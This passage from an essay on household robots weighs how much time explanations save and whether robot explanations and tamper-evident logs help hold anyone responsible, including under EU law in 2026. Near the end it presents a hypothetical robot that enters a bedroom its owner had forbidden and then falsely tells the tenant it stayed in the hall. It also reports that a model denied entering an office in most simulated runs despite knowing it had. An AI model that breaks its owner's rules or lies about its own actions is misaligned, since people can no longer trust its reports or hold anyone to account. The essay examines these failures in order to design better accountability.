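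Das and colleagues measured whether people named the correct way to help the robot. Correct help is one part of efficiency, since a person who moves the right object the first time doesn't have to try again, but this measure leaves out the time spent listening to the explanation. They didn't measure how long people took to help, and nobody had to carry out the remedy they had named. The researchers also assumed that an explanation could be any length, and left the trade-off between detail and brevity to future work.

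### Speaking before or after the failure

A robot that can predict a failure could save people both the failed attempt and the work of guessing its cause. LeMasurier and colleagues showed 186 people videos of a physical Fetch robot getting a screw for a gearbox kit while a person interfered by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the kit's tray out of reach. In one version, the robot reported only that it couldn't complete its task. In another, it said which step had failed and why, for example that it couldn't pick up a screw because it hadn't detected one. In the third, it warned that it wouldn't be able to do the next step because one of its assumptions no longer held. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from a list.

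| Share who chose the right cause | Bare report of failure | Explanation after the failure | Warning before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The warnings contained more information than the later explanations, so this is weaker evidence for speaking early than it seems. The warnings gave the reason, such as an unreachable tray, while the later explanations only named the step that went wrong. Based on Das's experiments, we would expect the reason to help whenever people hear it. Isolating the effect of timing would require the robot to give the same reason whether it speaks before or after the error.

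The ratings of timing have a similar problem. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the robot had spoken at an appropriate time was 5.5 for the warnings, 4.4 for the later explanations and 3.8 for the bare reports. Yet the robot gave the later explanations and the bare reports at the same moment. People seem to judge a wait partly by what the robot tells them afterwards. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for quite a while and then just announced that it had failed. LeMasurier and colleagues didn't test whether the warnings made the work faster.

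Robots may save a lot of time by offering help before people ask for it. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) reports that people working with a robot took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it, about 12% of their total time on the task. Two never asked, and two stared at the robot in apparent frustration. A robot that detected such stares and offered a brief explanation could save most of those two minutes, provided it didn't interrupt people who were only thinking.

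### Counting the seconds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a household robot takes 8 seconds to explain an action, 5% of its actions fail, and explaining a failure saves a person 60 seconds of guesswork. If the robot explains every action, the person spends 8 seconds listening to each explanation and saves an average of 3. If it explains only its failures, each explanation saves a net 52 seconds.

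| Over 100 actions | Listening | Guesswork saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every action | 800 seconds | 300 seconds | 500 seconds lost |
| Explain failures only | 40 seconds | 300 seconds | 260 seconds gained |

More generally, if *p* is the failure rate, *S* the time saved per failure and *c* the listening time, explaining every action saves an average of *pS* − *c* seconds per action. This saves time only when *p* is greater than *c*/*S*, which is about 13% here. Explaining only failures saves an average of *p*(*S* − *c*) seconds per action, so it saves time at any failure rate as long as listening takes less time than guessing.

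The second policy requires a robot that knows when it has failed. If it notices only 80% of its failures and reports 10% of its successes as failures, the gain over 100 actions falls from 260 seconds to

4 × 52 − 9.5 × 8 = 132 seconds.

The explanation also has to be right. Suppose a wrong one sends the person off to check the battery when the brush is jammed, and wastes as much time as a right one saves. If the explanation is right with probability *q*, the gain per failure is

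60*q* − 60(1 − *q*) − 8 = 120*q* − 68 seconds,

which is positive only when *q* is above about 57%. In the tests by Love and colleagues, 93% of their system's explanations were entirely right, compared with 66% of a single LLM's. If we count all the others as wrong, the gains per failure come to about 44 and 11 seconds. Faithfulness is therefore a question of speed as well as honesty.

The 60 seconds is the least certain figure in the example because it depends on how many people would have found the fault without an explanation. In the gearbox videos, warnings about the unreachable tray raised the share who knew the cause by 48 percentage points. If an explanation that effective takes 8 seconds, it saves time overall when a wrong diagnosis wastes more than about 17 seconds (8/0.48). For the moved bin, the increase was only 13.5 points because many people had seen the bin move, so an 8-second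 explanation would save time only if a wrong diagnosis wasted more than about a minute.

### Short and long explanations

The length of an explanation is easier to control than the failure rate. The petrol-station experiment gives the wording of each kind of explanation for a robot with a low battery, so we can estimate how long each would take to speak at 150 words a minute. (The participants read them.)

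| What the explanation contained | Words | Seconds aloud | Helped people find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action | 11 | 4 | No |
| Failed action and cause | 21 | 8 | Yes |
| Previous actions and failed action | 32 | 13 | No |
| Previous actions, failed action and cause | 45 | 18 | Yes |

Including the cause in an explanation adds four seconds, which is worth the time. Including previous actions adds about ten more, but Robb and colleagues report significant differences in finding the fault only between explanations with a cause and those without one. The longest version won the most trust, though the researchers suspect that expert operators would find it too wordy.

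A study from Naples also provides weak evidence for brevity. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi had people watch clips of a robot moving and folding clothes, with or without captions, and put the clips in order. Participants averaged 7.19 out of 8 with short captions throughout, 6.63 with no captions and 5.75 with detailed ones. Those who saw detailed captions only when the robot did something unexpected averaged 6.73. None of the differences was significant, and some groups had fewer than ten people after the researchers removed careless participants. The captions also described what the robot was doing, for example "Folding the cloth", but not why. At most, the results suggest that a running commentary should be short and that a robot should give details only when it does something unexpected.

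Some explanations can't save time, however short they are. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece. In one condition it then apologised and blamed technical issues, which would take about six seconds to say. The arm was already moving again by then, so nobody had anything to fix. People rated robots that acknowledged their failures as more intelligent and trustworthy, but those ratings, which were the outcomes the researchers set out to measure, can't show whether the puzzles went faster. For two other kinds of failure, the robot that explained itself fully also corrected its own mistake, so it is hard to attribute any benefit to the explanation alone.

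Even researchers who measure time can leave out the time people spend listening. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people fill a shelf together with a physical Baxter robot, which failed with 9 of the 16 objects. They timed how long people took to resolve each failure, but started the clock when the robot stopped talking. When the robot couldn't reach the shelf, its shortest explanation and request had nine words in total ("I can't place the object" and "Place it for me"). The longest version, which *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) gives in full, has 34. Spoken at the same speed, the longest version takes ten seconds longer, or a minute and a half over nine such failures, and the measured times would not include this difference.

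### What attention costs

People don't have to spend time listening to an explanation on a screen, but they still have to look at it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in the video game Minecraft as quickly as possible, with a computer-controlled partner that collected and crafted materials. Some players saw a short phrase describing the partner's current decision, while others saw a flowchart of its decision rules with the active branch highlighted. Novices did better with explanations, although the more complicated ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. The researchers conclude that the experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from understanding their partner.

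A separate experiment by the same team helps to explain this. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask 48 people what was going on. Explanations helped people understand their partner's decisions and predict what it would do next, but didn't help them perceive what was happening at that moment, because they could already see the partner's view on their screens. The partner had no body, so these results may not fully apply to a kitchen, where people have to watch their hands. If anything, looking up at a flowchart would disrupt their work more there.

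In other tasks, explanations make no measurable difference to speed. In the question-answering experiment from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which compared seven kinds of explanation with none among 286 people, neither completion time nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The participants did not have to help a robot recover from a failure, so an explanation could save them time only by making an answer easier to choose.

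Experience matters again when the robot asks for help. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which people act on a robot's written request, for example by connecting two of its parts. "Experts" saw labels with the parts' invented names, such as Vornak, and "novices" saw the same parts without labels. When a request written by a person used only these names, 89% of experts succeeded but only 7% of novices did. Requests that described what the parts looked like instead of naming them worked for 86% of experts and 69% of novices. Describing colour and shape could therefore save a newcomer several minutes, though an engineer who knows the parts hardly needs the description.

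### Delay and wordiness in language models

Ekpo and colleagues also tested 24 requests written by three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), which 70 people acted on in 560 attempts. Experts succeeded 74% of the time and novices 57.5%. Novices did somewhat better with the LLMs' requests than earlier novices had done with people's, and they were faster. Their median time to drive the robot to a hidden goal, for example, was 81 seconds, compared with 152 for the earlier novices. But the researchers collected the two sets of results separately and included failed attempts in the times, so they warn against reading the difference as a gain in efficiency. The requests also told people what to do, and people can follow an instruction without knowing why the robot needs it.

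In the game, the requests were ready before anyone needed them, but a robot in a home would have to write its explanation while somebody waited. Love and colleagues' system took 1.7 seconds, while the small mobile robot that Sotomi, Kodi and Arab built took about 20. With a 20-second wait, the hypothetical 8-second explanation takes 28 seconds, and the gain per failure falls from 52 seconds to 32. The gain might be smaller still, because few people will stand still for 20 seconds, and anyone who starts guessing loses some of the time the explanation was meant to save.

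People are sensitive to delays of even a few seconds. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites earlier findings that people can take a wait of 4.5 to 5 seconds as a negative response, and that delays during tasks with robots lead to frustration and anger. Fillers can make a wait more pleasant but don't shorten it, and simple ones such as "uh" may make a robot seem less intelligent. Engineers could avoid much of the wait by having the robot immediately speak a fixed sentence from its log, such as "I can't reach the tray", and using the LLM only for follow-up questions.

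Mazzola and colleagues warn that LLMs' explanations can also be wordy and disrupt the flow of an interaction, especially in a group. If a robot gives an 18-second explanation to five people at a dinner party, it takes up 90 seconds of their combined attention, perhaps to save one of them a minute. If the robot points at the tray it can't reach, it may need only two or three words.

### When a robot should explain more

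A single explanation may help a new user many times. If the owner learns on the first day that the robot can't reach the top shelf, and stops asking it to, an 8-second explanation could prevent a failure every week. Repeating it a tenth time helps very little, because the owner already knows. Khanna and colleagues tried shortening the robot's explanations over four rounds, in one condition from the longest version down to a shake of the head. They found that people's satisfaction in each round depended on both the current explanation and what the robot had told them earlier. A robot that records what it has told each person could shorten its explanations accordingly, although it would have to start again when a visitor took over.

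Explaining an action in advance can be worthwhile when the task is dangerous, even if the action will almost certainly succeed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot carrying hot oil will collide with someone, and its owner would gladly spend an hour to prevent that. A warning that reliably prevented the collision would be worth 36 seconds (1% of 3,600), so an 8-second warning would be worthwhile. But if the robot gave similar warnings when carrying harmless things like cushions, people would probably stop listening.

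None of these experiments measured how long a whole job takes when an LLM controls a physical robot and explains what it is doing. Researchers could have human-robot pairs prepare a meal or unpack a delivery on several days, with both natural and planted faults. The robot would stay silent, speak a fixed sentence from its log, or give the LLM's own explanation. When it spoke, it would do so either before or after a failure, with the same content each time. Researchers would have to time the whole job, including the LLM's delay, the listening, and any time lost to wrong explanations. Several days would be enough to show whether explanations save newcomers time at first, and whether the same explanations start to slow them down once they know the robot.

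## Whether explanations help to hold someone responsible

Suppose a tenant comes home to find her bedroom door open and her lamp broken. The household robot belongs to her flatmate, who has told it to keep out of that room. She asks whether it went in, and it answers, "No, I stayed in the hall." To hold anyone to account for the lamp, she needs four things:

1. a record of where the robot went and what it did
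2. an account of why it did so
3. a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an insurer, that can question the account
4. a person or company that has to bear the consequences, for example by paying for the lamp or correcting the software.

The robot's explanation can supply the second of these and, if true, can point to the first, but it can't supply the other two. Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, draw on the political scientist Richard Mulgan, who describes accountability as an exchange in which one side asks for answers and for things to be put right, and the other answers and accepts responsibility if necessary. Kunze and colleagues have the robot answer, but someone else has to accept responsibility.

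The tenant may not even need the explanation. If a log shows the robot was beside the lamp when the lamp fell, the owner may well pay without anyone learning why the robot was there. The reason matters more to an engineer trying to prevent another accident, and to companies arguing over which of them caused this one. GRACE therefore goes too far in claiming that explanations are essential to accountability, and it supports the claim only by citing a survey of explainable AI.

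### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. The device keeps a secure log of events for investigators to use after an accident or a near miss, and makes no ethical decisions itself. Such recorders can store data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making software. In the tenant's case, that would include the robot's position, the commands to its wheels and the task it was attempting.

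A robot produces far more data than an investigator can read, so Kunze, Jirotka and colleagues propose letting investigators question the recorder in ordinary language. In their example, a robot arm has injured someone, and the investigator asks what the robot was doing between ten and eleven on Monday, whether it was working alone and whether it saw anyone. The reply is that the robot was assembling something by itself, that somebody entered its workspace at 10:29 and that it detected abnormal forces on the arm at 10:34.

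The software first matches the words in each question to entries in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about the robot and its surroundings. It then passes the relevant part of the graph to a language model, which writes the answer. The software stores the conversation in a separate graph, so the investigator can ask a follow-up question without repeating the date.

The imagined dialogue ends without explaining why the arm was still moving five minutes after somebody walked in. An investigator would want to know this, and could find out only if the recorder had stored what the safety software concluded about that person. Kunze and colleagues also warn that they can't guarantee that the language model reasons properly from the facts it receives. They describe a design and some open problems, and report no trial with investigators.

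Privacy is one of those problems, and it is serious in a home. A recorder that can prove the robot entered the tenant's bedroom may also have filmed the room. The design could limit the loss of privacy by giving different people access to different graphs, so that the owner could learn that the robot went in without seeing what was inside.

### Making changes to the log visible

A log is poor evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly edit it. Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, combined a log that reveals tampering with an LLM that answers questions about it. They use a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the message. The robot computes

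*h*₀ = hash(random data),

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the *i*th protected message and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each code depends on the one before, so changing a message changes its own code and every later one. The robot sends the codes to Ethereum, a public ledger with copies on many computers. The messages themselves stay private, but an outsider who receives the log can recompute the codes and compare them with the ledger. (The experiments used a simulated version of Ethereum.)

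This protection costs data. When the researchers protected one message in ten, the recorder could lose more than 30% of the messages from sources that sent about a hundred or more per second. When they protected one in a hundred, it lost less than 5%. But somebody could then rewrite the 99 messages in between without breaking the chain. The robot in these tests reported its estimated position 1.925 times a second, so the recorder would protect one position every

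100 / 1.925 ≈ 52 seconds,

which is long enough for a robot to enter a bedroom, break a lamp and leave. A better scheme in the same study adjusts the interval to each source of messages. It protects one position in ten, or one about every five seconds, and loses less than 10% of the messages from any source. A manufacturer could probably afford to protect every position, since these messages are short and infrequent.

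The chain reveals changes made to the log after the robot has written it, but not whether the log was correct. If the robot records that it is in the hall when it is in the bedroom, the chain will preserve the error.

To test the explanations, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot with three destinations in a hospital. In the first scenario, nothing was in its way. In the second, an obstacle forced it to find another route to its second destination. In the third, something also blocked the only door to its first destination, so it had to cancel that trip. Software filtered the log, and a small LLM, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered 16 questions about each scenario, such as how many destinations the robot had reached and why it had changed its route. The researchers did this six times, which gave 288 answers.

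GPT-4 compared the answers with reference answers and judged at least about 75% of them correct in every scenario. The LLM consistently explained changes of route well. It was weaker on questions about places, answering only a little over half of them correctly in the first scenario, and it had trouble identifying where the robot had started. In the third scenario, it sometimes failed to identify that a trip which began normally had ended in cancellation. Newer models would probably do better, but the questions it answered poorly are the ones an investigator would ask. Seventeen people rated a sample of 48 answers and generally liked them, but they disagreed about some of the factually wrong ones.

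An investigator should therefore use such a system as an index. It can find the minute when the robot changed rooms, and the investigator can then read the entry.

### What a log leaves open

The hospital robot's log could also show why it changed its route, because its navigation software followed a behaviour tree. When an LLM makes the decision, the log may not show the reason, as with the robot that recorded only a low score for vacuuming. The tenant's robot might have recorded this:

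| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:06:10 | Message from the owner: "Find the cat" |
| 14:06:12 | Scene: bedroom door ajar, no cat in sight |
| 14:06:15 | Language model's decision: search the bedroom |
| 14:06:40 | Position: bedroom |
| 14:07:05 | Unexpected force on the left arm |
| 18:30:20 | Answer to the tenant: "No, I stayed in the hall" |

These entries show that the robot went in, that the LLM sent it there and that it probably hit something. They don't show whether the model failed to apply the rule about the bedroom, gave priority to a missing cat, or treated the open door as permission. Reasoning text might mention one of these causes, but it can leave out the real one.

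A more detailed log would at least let an engineer rerun the decision with one thing changed, such as the door closed or the rule moved to the top of the prompt. The log would have to record the exact prompt, the model version and the settings that control the model's random choices. A manufacturer that rents its model would also need the supplier to agree to keep old versions available.

### What the law requires in December 2026

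European law includes duties to explain and to keep logs, but few of them apply to robots in private homes. The best-known is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which lets a person ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly seriously, and it must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring, but not for housework. The definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so the tenant can't use this right against her flatmate.

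A care home is a deployer, and some of its robots might be listed in Annex III, which includes systems that recognise emotions. This could cover a robot that judges from residents' faces or voices whether they are uncomfortable. A resident would still have to show that the robot's decision had serious enough effects.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little to apply to yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports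 that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

Supporters of a right to explanation see it as a way to seek legal redress. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a more sceptical view that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by a similar right in EU data protection law.

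Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The Omnibus postponed both requirements. It also clarified which AI counts as a safety component, a status that can make AI in a product high-risk. AI that serves only convenience or automation has no safety function, so a manufacturer could argue that an LLM that decides when to vacuum isn't covered. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a court might think that this includes an LLM that steers a heavy robot around a flat.

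The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to apply from January 2027. It requires some machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can show an authority that the machine complies. It largely excludes household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners. A humanoid that cooks and carries things is harder to classify. For machines that the regulation covers, the Omnibus replaces most of the AI Act's direct requirements with matching ones that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

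The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) would help the tenant most. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The tenant would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect broke her lamp. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the log. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that one is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

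This directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep fewer logs, because they can't disclose a log they never kept. Even the logs they do keep may be gone by the time someone brings a claim. People can generally bring claims for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, but the logging rules require manufacturers to keep records for only six months or a year.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an engineers' association, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems. According to Kunze and colleagues, who cite a draft of the standard, one of the five levels is the ability to give particular groups of people explanations they can understand.

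| Rule | What it provides | Does it reach a robot in a private home? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation from the deployer | No, if the user is a private person |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs | Only if the robot's AI is high-risk, and not before December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Records for the authorities | Probably not, if the robot is a household appliance |
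| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence and presumed defects | Yes, for newly marketed robots that cause injury or damage |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency | Only if the manufacturer adopts it |

### Responsibility along the supply chain

Doğan, Markelius and Gunes doubt that explanations will make companies answerable. They object that a robot's after-the-fact justifications, which they call "performative rationalisations", hide disputed value judgements inside the model. Suppose the tenant's robot had admitted going in and said, "I knew you would want me to find the cat." That sounds like a fact about the tenant, but it assumes that finding a cat justifies entering somebody's bedroom.

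They also object that developers can spread responsibility along a worldwide supply chain by pointing to the enormous scale and supposed neutrality of a model's training data, while a few technology companies keep control of the models. The companies can then present harm as an inevitable by-product of general-purpose AI instead of a foreseeable result of their design choices. Commercial interests may also shape the explanations that people receive, since a manufacturer would prefer an explanation that cites an open door to one that cites a cheap sensor.

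A log can counter some of this if it records what each part of the system passed to the next.

| What the log shows | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The rule about the bedroom was never in the robot's settings | The owner, or the manufacturer if the settings had no place for it |
| The rule was in the settings but not in the prompt | The manufacturer |
| The rule was in the prompt, and the model still chose the bedroom | The manufacturer and the model's supplier |
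| The model chose the hall, and the robot drove into the bedroom | The manufacturer, or the supplier of the controller |

In the third case, the manufacturer may say that the model ignored a clear instruction, and the supplier may say that nobody should rely on its model to guard a bedroom door. An explanation from the robot wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which company should have prevented the mistake. Under the Product Liability Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from one of them and leave them to divide the cost.

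The law does less about the value judgements. A robot that enters a bedroom without breaking anything still intrudes, but the directive provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an invasion of privacy by itself. The tenant would have to rely on other law, such as data protection rules if the robot filmed her room.

### The robot that denies it

Defenders of explanations can reply that even a false account is useful, because it becomes evidence when someone compares it with a log. The tenant's robot logged that it was in the bedroom at 14:06:40, but at 18:30:20 it told her it had stayed in the hall. She now has grounds to complain both that the robot went into her room and that it gives false reports. The second complaint may worry the manufacturer more, since it affects every customer who asks a robot what it has been doing.

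The comparison can also narrow down the fault. The log had the right room, which rules out a misperception, so the LLM either never received that entry or contradicted it. The prompt for the 18:30 answer would show which. The second is realistic, since Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering an office in most of the simulated runs described earlier, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. A manufacturer that uses a model with published results like these can hardly call such a denial unforeseeable.

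The reply works only if somebody compares the robot's denial with the log. A tenant who believes the robot will probably blame the cat and never ask for the log. Without the denial she might have looked into it, so a false account that nobody checks leaves her worse off than silence would. If she does ask, the log may be on a server that only the owner or the manufacturer can reach. Even if the log proves the denial false, it doesn't show why the robot went in.

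Manufacturers could prevent many of these denials by having the robot report its location directly from the log: "I was in the bedroom from 14:06 to 14:08." If the LLM adds a reason, the robot should store it in the same protected log. If the robot later gives the owner or an insurer a different reason, anyone with access to the log can compare the two.

The flatmates will probably settle a dispute over a broken lamp between themselves, because a lawyer would cost more than the lamp. The robot's owner can question it, read the log and pay for the lamp. The manufacturer can help most by letting both flatmates see the log entry for 14:06:40 on their phones.
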